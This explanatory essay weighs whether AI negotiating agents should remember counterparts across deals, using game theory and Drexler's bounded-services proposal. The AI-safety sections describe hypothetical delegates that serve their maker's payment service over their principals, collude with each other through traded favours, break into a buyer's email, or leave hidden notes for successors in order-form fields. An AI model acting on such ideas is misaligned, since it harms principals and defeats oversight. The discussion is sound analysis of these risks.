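# Repeated negotiation with the same counterpart: what memory across sessions is worth and what it risks

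## What a negotiator can carry from one deal to the next

Repeated negotiation is bargaining between the same two parties over a series of separate deals. For example, a union and an employer negotiate again when their agreement expires, and a shop reorders from the same wholesaler every month. The negotiators usually remember the previous deal, so each side knows something about how the other bargains.

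Software now does some of this bargaining. Researchers have run a yearly competition for negotiating programs since 2010 (Renting, 2025, *Learning in automated negotiation*), and agents built on large language models can haggle in ordinary prose. A program's builder can let it keep what it learned about a counterpart (the party on the other side of the table) or erase that information after every deal. This choice may affect the prices the program gets for its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) and how far the principal can trust it to pursue only the principal's ends.

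### One deal in numbers

The running example comes from *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models bargain with each other repeatedly. A seller has an item that costs 43 to produce, and a buyer has a budget of 63. Neither knows the other's figure. They take turns naming a price, with a message attached, and have at most ten turns. The figures are deliberately not multiples of five, because the game was harder for the models that way. Suppose the two meet on the first of every month.

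A session is one complete negotiation, from first offer to agreement or breakdown. Liu and colleagues call it an episode, and other papers call it a game or an encounter.

A party's reservation value is the worst outcome it would accept. Here, the seller would accept no less than 43 and the buyer would pay no more than 63. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls the distance between the two limits the bargaining range, which in this case is 20. If the item cost 70 to make, the range would be negative, and no deal would be possible unless one party's limit moved.

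A party's limit depends on its fallback. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) treats the reservation value as what a party receives if the talks fail, and uses a toy case to show how it changes the best offer. Bo can propose one restaurant to a friend. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo and the friend would accept it with probability 0.9, while sushi is worth 0.9 but has only a 0.2 probability of acceptance. With nothing to eat at home, Bo should propose fast food, which has an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. With a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi becomes the better proposal, at 0.34 against 0.29. A better fallback can therefore justify a riskier offer. In the monthly trade, a seller with another customer ready to pay 55 has a reservation price of 55, whatever the item cost to make, and can hold out for more. Each side therefore has reason to hide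 its own limit and find out the other's.

Individual utility is the value one party gets from a session. The seller gets the price minus 43 and the buyer gets 63 minus the price, so a deal at 53 gives each 10, and one at 60 gives the seller 17 and the buyer 3. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. Social welfare is the sum of the two utilities. In this game it is 20 at any price inside the range and zero without a deal, so memory can raise the total only by preventing failed talks. Any other gain for the seller is an equal loss for the buyer.

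Deals with more than one term are different because a negotiator who has learned what the other side wants can make both parties richer. In a second game that Liu and colleagues used, one party holds 25 units of good X and 5 of good Y, and the other holds the reverse. Each values its plentiful good at 0.5 a unit and its scarce one at 2.5. If each gives the other ten units of its plentiful good, each gains 20, for a total of 40. If each gives all 25, each gains 50, for a total of 100. Whether memory helps the party that remembers is therefore a separate question from whether it helps the pair.

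### Three things that carry over

After a few months, the seller has noticed that the buyer offers about 48 until around the eighth turn, then jumps to about 57 to avoid leaving without a deal. The seller now has a counterpart model (computer scientists say "opponent model"), which is an estimate of a particular counterpart's preferences, limits or way of bargaining. A seller with this model stops making concessions in the early turns, because the buyer will give way later. The model can also include the buyer's limit, since someone who once paid 58 has a budget of at least 58, unless the budget has since changed.

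*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this inference into a simulation in which a language model runs online shops for a year and buys stock repeatedly from the same suppliers. A supplier never sells below a hidden floor, and the floor for a given product stays the same across sessions. The lowest price the agent has paid is therefore an upper bound on the floor, and later deals can only lower that bound. One supplier opened at ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75 and a floor of ¥101.27. The agent struck nine deals with that supplier over the year. It bought close to the floor for a while, then accepted a worse price in one session and never got the old one back, even though the floor had not changed.

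Such a model can also mislead. Some suppliers in the simulation are swindlers whose floors Fan and colleagues inflated towards one and a half times what an honest supplier would need. An agent that patiently bargains one of them down is still approaching a bad price. Limits can also change between sessions. In one variant of their game, Liu and colleagues redrew the seller's cost before every session. Their adaptive buyer still did well, though it could carry over knowledge of how the seller bargained but not of what the item cost.

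Agents store their models of a counterpart in several forms. The shopkeeping agent keeps up to 20 titled notes outside its running conversation, which the system trims when it grows too long. Closed deals do not reappear on their own, so the agent loses any price it does not note. Renting's competitors wrote files to a directory. Liu and colleagues give the record of past sessions to a second language model, which summarises the counterpart's habits and then plays the counterpart so that the agent can rehearse an offer.

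Reputation is what others believe about a negotiator because of its past conduct. Suppose a buyer has heard from other customers that a seller never bluffs. When the seller mentions a rival offer of 55, the buyer believes it and either beats 55 or leaves. A seller without that reputation would have to prove the rival offer or spend several turns while the buyer tested the claim. *Tough guys finish last* (Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan, 2002) describes reputations as socially constructed labels that organise our image of another person.

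A negotiator's reputation exists in the counterpart's mind, so the negotiator cannot delete it, and it can affect a negotiation even if it is false. Harvard's Program on Negotiation recounts experiments in which Tinsley and O'Connor told participants that they would face someone with a tough, cooperative or unknown reputation. The descriptions were made up and assigned at random, yet they changed what participants expected and how well both sides did. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that reputations are hard to change because people look for behaviour that fits them and disregard behaviour that does not.

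Relationship capital is goodwill and trust between two parties that make later deals easier or better. By the sixth month, perhaps, each side expects fair treatment, and they settle at 53 after two or three messages. When the seller's cost rises to 49 one month, the buyer takes the seller's word for it and pays 56, which again splits the gain evenly. A reputation can reach customers who have never dealt with the seller, but relationship capital exists only between the two parties and depends on both. If the buyer's purchasing manager leaves, much of it may be lost, however well the seller remembers their dealings. Trust in the seller's firm may extend to whoever the firm sends next, but trust in one particular negotiator may not.

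### Learning across sessions and adapting within one

Negotiators also learn within a session, without any memory of earlier deals. A seller who hears offers of 45, 46 and 46 again can conclude that this buyer concedes slowly. Renting uses "learning" more narrowly, to mean changing behaviour between sessions using information recorded in earlier ones.

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) defines a strategy as a function that takes the history of the negotiation so far and returns a move, which may be a new offer, an acceptance or an exit. If that history covers only the current session, the negotiator can adapt during the session, but learning across sessions requires a history that includes earlier ones.

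MiCRO, the strategy in that paper's title, adapts only within a session. As a seller ranking whole-number prices from 80 down to 43, with no limit on turns, it opens at 80. Each time the buyer names a new price, MiCRO comes down by one; when the buyer repeats a price, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It accepts as soon as the buyer's offer is at least as good as the next price on its list. It therefore matches a generous buyer step for step and barely moves for a stubborn one. The next month it opens at 80 again, even against a buyer it has met a dozen times.

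DreamTeam109Agent, which competed alongside MiCRO in the 2022 league that Renting analysed, does learn across sessions. It stores one number for each counterpart, the percentage of its own best outcomes that it will accept. If past sessions with that counterpart went badly, it raises the percentage and so accepts a wider range of outcomes in the next session.

### Three ways to build the negotiator

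An agent with persistent memory bases its next move on the offers made so far in the current session (*h*), the mandate (*m*), and whatever it has kept from completed sessions (*C*). The mandate is the principal's instructions for the deal, including its aims, its limits and the authority to agree. In most of the systems described above, the agent also decides what goes into *C*.

A bounded delegate has one deal, a fixed mandate and no goals beyond that deal. It bases its choices on *h* and *m* alone. To keep it that way, the principal resets it after each session by erasing everything it stored. Renting did this to a whole league by emptying every agent's storage directory after every negotiation. In the monthly trade, the seller's delegate would arrive on the first of the month knowing the cost of 43 and its instructions, with no memory of the buyer.

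The remaining design keeps the reset but gives the delegate a record *R* of past dealings to use for one deal. The principal owns *R* and can inspect and edit it. The record might note that the buyer paid 58 in March and tends to move in the last three turns. The delegate bargains from *h*, *m* and *R*, and the principal then wipes the delegate's memory and decides what to add to the record. *R* could match *C* word for word, but the two differ in who controls them. That difference shrinks if the principal files whatever summary the delegate writes.

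A reset erases only one side's memory. The buyer still remembers that the seller dropped from 60 to 54 in the final turn last month and will wait for another late drop, while the seller's new delegate doesn't know about the first one. The seller's reputation, good or bad, also survives the reset. So does half of the relationship capital, because the buyer still expects fair treatment. But the new delegate doesn't know of any understanding between the two sides unless the mandate or the record mentions one.

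Renting's figures show that the other side's memory matters even to a negotiator that has none. Some entrants in the league never stored anything, so emptying their directories could not change how they behaved. Their scores still changed, because their counterparts could remember in only one version of the tournament. Renting attributes the shift to counterparts that had become better at reaching agreement with them, so being remembered can be a benefit. *E-Commerce Bench* is a weaker test of this. The history of past deals goes into its suppliers' prompts, but a separate rule-based program sets every price, and the language model only puts that program's decisions into words.

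### Lasting memory and lasting goals

The choice between these designs also bears on AI safety. Many of the field's worries concern systems that pursue open-ended goals over an unlimited time, because such a system could have reasons to resist correction or to gather influence that nobody meant it to have. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes relying instead on AI services, which LessWrong, a forum for such debates, defines as systems that deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Bargaining may be an argument against this alternative, since the prospect of later deals changes the best strategy today, and a firm might want a negotiator that plans for years. The strength of that argument depends on how much better a long-lived agent bargains than a bounded delegate. If the agent took 16 of the 20 units each month where the delegate took 10, firms would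 have a continuing incentive to use long-lived agents. If the delegate bargains nearly as well, bargaining gives little reason to build agents with lasting goals, and the case for them has to come from some other kind of work.

An agent can have lasting memory without lasting goals, or the reverse. The shopkeeping agent of Fan and colleagues has both. It keeps notes, and its task is to finish the year with as much money as possible, so it may sensibly accept a poor deal in March to do better in November. An agent with the same notes whose whole task is today's order has no stake in anything after today.

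Erasing an agent's memory does not erase the aims that its design or training gave it. MiCRO stores nothing and pursues the same ranking of outcomes in every session, which is harmless when the ranking is the principal's own. Suppose, however, that a seller uses a delegate whose maker trained it to steer customers towards the maker's payment service. If the seller wipes its memory every month, the delegate will start steering again after each wipe. Wiping limits the damage because the delegate cannot build on last month's attempt, but the seller still faces agency risk, the risk that a delegate acts for ends other than its principal's.

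## The case for a negotiator that remembers its counterparts

Economists worked out most of the case for memory before software could negotiate. Two parties who expect to meet again, and who can react to what happened last time, can make threats and promises that strangers cannot. They also don't have to learn about each other from scratch each time. Some writers on AI conclude that competition will favour agents that persist between jobs over services that end with the job.

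### Punishing a cheat

Suppose the seller and the buyer have agreed on a price, but each can still cheat. The seller can ship poorer goods than promised, and the buyer can pay weeks late. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if cheating is each party's best move whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. In the example Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use in *Discounted Repeated Games*, each party gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single deal, both cheat and each gets 1.

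If they meet every month, both can follow a simple rule. Each stays honest as long as everyone has been honest so far, and after any cheating, both cheat forever. Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff today. It is lower if a party is impatient or if the relationship might end. With the other side following the rule, a party can expect:

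- from honesty, 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from cheating now, 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Each party has to value next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14.

The more a negotiator can gain by cheating, the more patient it must be for cooperation to last. When Jackson and colleagues raise the payoff from cheating to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9. The general formula in Modica's *Notes for Repeated Games* (2025) divides the one-time gain from cheating by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later period. Here the gain is 7 and the later loss is 2 a month, which gives 7/9.

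The threat requires memory, because a delegate with no memory and no record sees the same empty history every month. According to Modica's notes, if the other side's future play does not depend on what a player does today, the player's best move is the one that would be best in a single deal. So a buyer who faces such a delegate pays late every time. If the delegate ships good quality regardless, the buyer collects 5 a month and the seller gets nothing. If the seller expects late payment and ships poor goods, each gets 1 a month. At δ = 0.9, that stream is worth 10 to each of them, compared with 30 from honest dealing.

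Memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both sides know that December's deal is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in December. November's conduct then can't affect December's, so they cheat in November too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Memory can also sustain an unfair arrangement. In a game Modica works through, each player gets 4 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 6 and the victim loses 2. The players can alternate between honest periods and periods in which player 1 cheats player 2, for averages close to 5 and 1. Player 2 will accept this, under threat of permanent cheating, if the discount factor is at least about 0.77.

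### A reputation for standing firm

A negotiator may also want the other side to believe that it never gives way. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study this with a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another, but the same game can also describe haggling. Suppose the buyer can demand a last-minute discount each month. A buyer who doesn't ask gets 0. One who asks gains ½ if the seller gives in and loses ½ if the seller walks away. The seller gets more than 1 if the buyer doesn't ask, 0 by giving in and −1 by walking away.

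When everyone knows which session is last, a reputation for firmness seems impossible. The seller will give in during the last session because there is no later buyer to impress. Walking away in the session before therefore achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier session. Kreps and Wilson suppose instead that buyers see a small probability *p* that the seller actually prefers walking away to giving in. In their equilibrium, a buyer with *n* sessions left (counting the current one) makes no demand as long as *p* is greater than (½)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten, demands start only when three sessions remain. If it is one in a thousand, no buyer makes a demand while more than ten remain.

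Such a small doubt is enough because an ordinary seller has good reason to imitate a stubborn one. The seller loses 1 today by walking away. But giving in even once proves that the seller is ordinary, so *p* drops to zero and the buyer demands a discount in every later session. The buyer knows the seller will reason this way and therefore doesn't demand a discount.

The buyers must be able to see all earlier moves. Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium whether the seller meets many buyers in turn or one buyer repeatedly. The equilibrium changes when the seller is also unsure about the buyer, who then has a reputation to protect too. Each side may hold out, hoping the other will give way first, and both lose money while they do. Two negotiators with long memories can therefore have more failed talks than two strangers, at least early on.

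Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. One player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but has seen all previous play. If the opponents think there is any chance that this player always takes the action it would most like to be committed to, the player earns nearly as much as if it were committed, provided it is patient enough.

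Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains the proof by counting how often the seller can surprise buyers by holding out. Suppose buyers start with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the seller always holds out for 58. Each time the seller holds out when the buyer thought this less than 50% likely, the suspicion at least doubles. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times. If buyers accept 58 whenever they think the seller is at least 50% likely to hold out, the seller loses at most nine deals, which matters little over a long enough series.

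The result depends on what the buyers can observe. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, finds that reputation can fail when buyers see what earlier buyers did but only a limited part of the seller's own record. Wolitzky describes a result in which buyers see only imperfect signs of the seller's behavior, so an occasional lapse goes unpunished. The seller takes advantage of this, and the lapses eventually wear the reputation away. Wolitzky also describes a model in which buyers look back over a fixed number of past sessions. A seller whose record is clean in all of them always exploits the current buyer, and then has to earn trust again.

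Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee is also weakest when the same two parties negotiate repeatedly. A buyer who will deal with the seller only once can accept the price of 58 and leave, but one who will return next month has to consider whether the seller will then ask for 62. Watching the seller hold at 58 for months doesn't tell the buyer, who has never accepted and so has never seen what the seller does next. Wolitzky notes that the guarantee can fail for this reason even when the seller is much more patient than the buyer. Some extra assumptions restore it, such as that the seller might be a type that punishes buyers who refuse.

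### Promises that no court could enforce

Businesses leave a lot out of their contracts. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers often exchanged forms with contradictory small print on the back, and neither side read the other's. One packaging manufacturer audited sample days from four years and found that 59.5% to 75% of its orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

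The same firms mostly settled their disputes without lawyers. Legally, a buyer who orders 1,000 widgets and then cancels owes the seller its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One purchasing agent said that when something goes wrong, "you get the other man on the telephone and deal with the problem." The agent added that nobody who wants to do business again reads out contract clauses.

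Macaulay called the findings preliminary and warned that the choice of firms could have biased them. Much later, in the *Stone Soup Mini-Course* on Indisputably, a dispute resolution blog, Macaulay reported that other studies of manufacturers and suppliers had largely supported the findings, though at least one critic disagreed.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, put this behaviour into a formal model. They define relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. Such an agreement can cover things that only the two parties can judge, or that would cost too much to write down in advance. Since no court can enforce it, keeping it has to be worthwhile for both sides. Their condition compares two amounts:

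total temptation to break the promise ≤ (surplus with the agreement − surplus under the best fallback) / *r*

Here *r* is the interest rate per period, and dividing a monthly gain by it gives the gain's present value. Suppose the buyer promises an extra 15 whenever a batch turns out especially well. The pair makes a surplus of 20 a month while they trust each other and 19 if trust breaks down and they haggle over each batch. At an interest rate of 5% a month, keeping that trust is worth (20 − 19)/0.05 = 20, which is more than 15, so the buyer pays. If haggling produced 19.5 instead, keeping the trust would be worth only 10, and the buyer would not pay. A better fallback improves a party's position in a single negotiation, but it can also make that party's unwritten promises less believable.

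This lets a negotiator that remembers its counterpart make deals that a stranger can't. It can accept a lower price now in return for a favour later, and the other side has reason to deliver. A delegate whose only record of past dealings is the written contract may mistake the favour for an invoice error.

### Knowing the other side already

The remaining argument is about information. A seller who has dealt with a buyer for a year knows roughly what the buyer's limit is and needs fewer offers to find a price. Memory can also change which information is worth seeking. Suppose the seller, whose costs are 43, believes the buyer's budget is equally likely to be 55 or 63 and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer a month. The budget will not change, and the buyer accepts any price within it.

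In a single deal, the seller should ask for 55. The buyer is sure to accept and the seller makes 12, against an expected 10 from asking for 63. But the seller learns nothing about the buyer's budget from an acceptance at 55. Over twelve monthly deals, a seller with no memory should still ask for 55 every time, which makes 144. A seller that remembers can ask for 63 in the first month, giving up an expected 2 to learn the budget, and then ask for exactly 63 or 55 in the other eleven months. The expected total is 10 + 11 × 16 = 186.

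These figures hold only if the buyer doesn't think ahead. A buyer with a budget of 63 who knows the seller keeps notes is better off refusing 63 in January, because refusing costs nothing that month and saves 8 in every later one. So a counterpart may reveal less to a negotiator that remembers, which is one of several strategic reasons to forget. The saving from memory is more dependable for facts the other side has no reason to hide, such as its preferred delivery days.

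### Why competition might favour agents that last

If memory brings all these gains, firms that use negotiators with memory should outcompete firms that don't. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a more general argument of this kind. It argues that "agents", which take actions themselves, will displace "tools", which only supply information for people to act on, like a map program that suggests a route.

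One reason is economic, since a person who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process. If human oversight accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, better software can make the system at most twice as fast. The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to collect, run an experiment, consult an outside memory and try again, whereas a tool can use only the data it receives. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

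*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. But Drexler, whose proposal for bounded AI services Gwern lists as an opposing view, expects narrower systems to win economically.

Applied to negotiation, the argument would be that a negotiator that lasts across sessions can test a buyer in January and use the answer in February. It can also build a reputation for firmness that helps it in the summer, and it can ignore its memory when it doesn't need it. A delegate limited to one session lacks these options, so on this argument, anyone who relies on one will lose business to competitors who use a lasting negotiator.

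Two steps in this reasoning are weak. A bounded delegate is already an agent in Gwern's sense, since it makes offers and closes deals without waiting for approval. The argument about slow human overseers is therefore a reason to use a delegate instead of an adviser, but not a reason to keep the same delegate for years rather than an afternoon. The short proof holds when the agent's options don't affect how the rest of the world behaves. A negotiator can ignore its own notes, but it can't stop the buyer from being more guarded because the notes exist. Unlike a map program choosing a route, a negotiator can therefore be worse off with more options.

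### Whose memory the arguments need

The four benefits of memory do not necessarily require the negotiator itself to remember. In the economic models, a player is whoever receives the payoffs, so when a firm uses a software negotiator, the player is the firm. The models require only that actions depend on the history, wherever it is stored. This condition still holds if the firm keeps the history in a file, uses it to write a mandate, and sends a new delegate to negotiate under that mandate.

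Punishment is the easiest benefit to transfer to a new delegate. The rule behind the 0.5 threshold requires only one fact about the past, whether anyone has cheated yet, and the principal can put that into a mandate in one line. The principal is often better placed than the delegate to know this fact, because poor goods and late payments come to light in the warehouse and the accounts department weeks after the negotiation has ended. But the principal learns of a lie told during the talks only from a transcript or the delegate's report. The buyer must also know that the principal keeps a record of past cheating. If the buyer believes that every new delegate arrives ignorant, even a perfect record will deter nothing until someone acts on it.

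For reputation, the counterpart's memory matters most. A seller who always holds out for 58 needs no memory, and a fixed mandate will produce that behaviour more reliably than a clever agent's judgement. Even the ordinary seller in Kreps and Wilson's main model, who sometimes gives way near the end, needs to know only how many sessions remain and how likely the buyer thinks it is that the seller is stubborn. The reputation carries over from last month's delegate to this month's only if the buyer attaches it to the firm rather than to one negotiator, and the principal cannot arrange that alone.

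Relational contracts are harder to assign to one side. The future business that backs the promise belongs to the firm, and so did some of the record-keeping in Macaulay's study. Some industrial buyers sent each supplier's top management a "report card" grading the supplier, and credit-rating services kept track of customers who paid late. But Macaulay also found salesmen and purchasing agents who had dealt with each other for five to 25 years, trading gossip about shortages and competitors for good treatment. Some of that goodwill probably belonged to the two people and would have left with them. An unwritten promise can also be lost if a delegate agrees to a favour and the principal wipes the delegate's memory before anyone writes the favour down. The firm will then break the promise because it doesn't know about it.

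A principal can pass information from one delegate to the next only if somebody can write it down. This limits human negotiators, because an experienced buyer may sense that a supplier is bluffing without being able to explain how. It matters less for the software negotiators described earlier, whose memories are already notes, files or a single stored percentage that a principal could copy. An agent that changed its own internal parameters after every deal would be an exception, since its principal could not simply read what it had learned. The principal would also have to do the planning. In the example with two possible budgets, the principal has to tell January's delegate to ask for 63, accept that the deal may fail, and pass the answer to February's delegate.

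Gwern's point about slow human overseers is stronger here. Reading one buyer's file each month takes a few minutes, but a retailer with ten thousand suppliers can't have a manager write every mandate. It would probably give the work to software, which would need a long memory. But the software could keep the files and draft the mandates without ever making an offer to a supplier.

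## The case for a fresh delegate for each deal

A retailer could have its software keep the files while separate, short-lived delegates make the offers, much like the plan Drexler set out in 2019. Drexler's concern is safety, since a system that does one job and then stops has little reason to scheme. Economists argue instead that a counterpart hides more from someone who will remember. If they are right, a principal can sometimes make more money with a delegate that forgets, even one it trusts completely.

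### Learning in one place and acting in another

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that software doesn't have to combine learning and working the way people do. People get better at bargaining by bargaining, which makes wiping a negotiator's memory look wasteful, but an AI system can do its learning separately. In section 2.4, Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist or engineer who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems, and whom we would still call intelligent. This separation is routine in software, because each released version of an AI system can be "a fixed, stable software object". Drexler writes in section 2.5 that "AI systems can act without learning, learn without acting".

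If each delegate starts fresh, the learning has to happen elsewhere. Section 16 uses self-driving cars as its example. The manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it to every car, rather than having each car learn from its own trips. With *N* cars on the road, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time it would take one car, and each car bears 1/*N* of the training cost. If the manufacturer quickly fixes the cause of each new error, any one car has at most about a one-in-*N* chance of being the car that makes it. Tesla was building roughly 100,000 such cars a year when Drexler wrote.

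A company that makes negotiators could use the pooled records of ten thousand sellers to improve its next version, which would then know how buyers tend to behave in the last three turns. But it would know little about any one buyer, who may have dealt with only a few of the company's clients. If it did know that buyer well, the clients might object that their deals were helping their competitors. Pooled learning can replace the general skill a negotiator picks up on the job, but it's a poor replacement for a model of a particular counterpart.

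A delegate that doesn't change is also easier to test, as Drexler points out in section I.6. A seller can run it through a thousand practice negotiations and expect it to behave the same way in the real one, much as MiCRO opens at the same price every month. An agent that has written 20 notes about real buyers since it was tested may behave differently.

In Section 19, Drexler argues that capable systems have a reason to protect themselves and gather resources only if they have goals about the open-ended future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a more intelligent version wouldn't need one. When a task has a limited scope and duration, seeking power is wasted effort, and developers who train for efficiency will tend to remove it. Similarly, a delegate whose job ends at the tenth turn gains nothing by making itself hard to replace for the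 next deal.

However, even a narrow goal can justify extreme actions. In section 19.3, Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Similarly, the aim of getting the best possible price from one buyer could justify breaking into the buyer's email. The mandate therefore has to limit the delegate's time, resources and methods as well as its aim, and wiping its memory afterwards does not set any of these limits.

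### Memory and collusion

In section 20, Drexler asks whether people could safely use several powerful AI systems to check each other's answers, or whether the systems would conspire to deceive them. Section 20.3 lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of actors, shared histories and objectives, and "iterated decision processes with universally observable actions". Collusion is harder among many different actors that each make a single decision and can't see most of what the others do. Drexler therefore favours using fixed systems with no memory on a series of problems, so that they make "history-blind, single-move decisions".

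Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions, and the list comes from reasoning about games, not from experiments. It also applies to bargaining because it is the theory of repeated games from the principals' side. Suppose the makers of two delegates have each trained their product to steer business towards the maker's own payment service, which charges a fee. In March, the seller's delegate agrees to use the service run by the maker of the buyer's delegate. In April, the buyer's delegate returns the favour. The buyer and seller pay an unnecessary fee each time. The arrangement depends on the same threat that keeps a buyer and seller honest, since a delegate that doesn't return the favour gets no more favours. If the principals wipe both delegates' memories after every deal, neither delegate can tell whether the other returned the favour.

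Memory across sessions makes cooperation possible because it lets a negotiator keep unwritten promises to a counterpart, but the negotiator can also keep such promises at its principal's expense. How often AI systems do this is an empirical question.

Forgetting removes only some of Drexler's conditions. Two delegates built on the same model are alike even if they have never met. The 2023 LessWrong post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's picture needs updating for this reason. Developers now adapt a few large models to many jobs, so a fault in one model can reach most of the systems built on it. In a footnote to section 20, Drexler considers an extreme version of the problem, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and settle on the same plan without communicating. He answers that systems this capable would also infer that rivals and critics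 exist, and would see that collusion was risky. That answer is weaker for a negotiation with one delegate on each side and nobody checking.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay by Drexler that revises section 20, keeps the point about history-blind decisions and adds free communication to the conditions that help collusion. Negotiators have to communicate. A principal could limit them to exchanging only prices, but that would make it harder to find trades that benefit both sides, such as giving up a plentiful good for a scarce one. The principal can restrict memory more easily, at least when the negotiators don't need it to make the deal.

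### Replies about continuity

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that bounded services could replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But Ngo doubted that such services would stay competitive, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example was writing the reply itself, which meant keeping in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and essays, and revising it along the way. Ngo couldn't see how one service would hold the impression while another wrote the essay. A seller's sense of a difficult buyer may be similar, and a one-page file may lose much of it.

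Ngo also argued that something has to combine the bounded services, and that this overseer would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out complex plans and monitor them. In the retailer's case, the software that writes the mandates is the overseer, and it does the long-term planning that the delegates no longer do. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well the pieces would compete with a single agent.

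Drexler expects people to keep making the long-term decisions. He argues in section II.5.5 of his report that speed matters less in strategy than in tactics and that people can judge the advice they get, so they have little reason to give up control. Ngo thought competition would lead them to give it up anyway. He argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy, a firm has no reason to keep the executive, and it may give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Using fresh delegates therefore reduces agency risk only if the principal stays in charge of whatever does the planning across deals. Even so, a single planner that has no contact with counterparts should be easier to monitor than ten thousand negotiators.

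In a LessWrong discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai objected that a service asked for a plan to cure cancer could finish in a limited time and still produce a plan with disastrous steps. Shah answered that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan, where people should find them easier to see and correct. His answer supports using mandates that a person can read.

Drexler points out that developers can run a trained system with its learning switched off. Shah objected that the real worry is a system that learns or plans while in use, and that even a system whose training has ended might do so if it can use an external memory. The shopkeeping agent described earlier has such a memory in its 20 notes. A principal who wants a bounded delegate must therefore clear the notes, the files and the conversation, as well as leave the model unchanged.

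One comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* recommends breaking work into the smallest possible tasks and erasing the system's input after each one, which it compares to how large technology companies keep their online services reliable. It also recommends passing as little as possible from one session to the next, in a fixed format with no room for a hidden message. But the discussion also gives reasons to expect leaks. Formats grow over time and collect unused space, and a system that can browse the web may find what other copies of it left there. For example, a seller's delegate could leave a note for its successor in the "special instructions" box of an order form.

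Another commenter expects developers to add continual learning to language models, so that the models keep changing as they work. A principal who wanted a fresh delegate would then have to restore an earlier copy of the model after each deal.

### Why a counterpart hides from someone who remembers

Factory managers in centrally planned economies had a reason not to produce too much, because if a factory beat its target, the planners learned that it could do more and raised the next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models it as a game between a planner and a firm that knows its own productivity. The planner can't promise to ignore what it learns in the first year, so a productive firm may pretend to be unproductive. To get the firm to work hard early on, the planner has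 to compensate it for the tougher terms that will follow.

A buyer who readily pays a high price faces the same problem, because the seller may never offer a low one again. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller who deals repeatedly with a buyer whose valuation is private. A small example shows how memory can cost the seller money.

A buyer values a good at either 10 or 4, with equal probability, and the value stays the same for two periods. The seller has no costs and names one price each period, which the buyer accepts or refuses. Both sides value money equally in the two periods, and a buyer with nothing to gain from refusing will accept.

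Suppose first that the buyer knows the seller will forget everything after the first period.

1. At a price of 10, only a high-value buyer accepts, so the seller expects 5. At a price of 4, every buyer accepts and the seller gets 4. The seller asks for 10.
2. In the second period, the seller knows no more than before and asks for 10 again.
3. A high-value buyer can't lower the second price by refusing the first, so it pays 10 both times. The seller expects 5 + 5 = 10 in total.

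Now suppose the seller remembers and can't make a binding promise about the second price.

1. In the second period, the seller asks for 10 if it thinks the buyer is more than 40% likely to have the high value, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the probability is lower, it asks for 4.
2. Suppose the seller starts at 10 and expects every high-value buyer to accept. A refusal would then prove that the buyer has the low value, and the price would fall to 4. But a high-value buyer gains nothing by paying 10, so it can refuse at no cost and gain 6 in the second period. The seller's plan fails.
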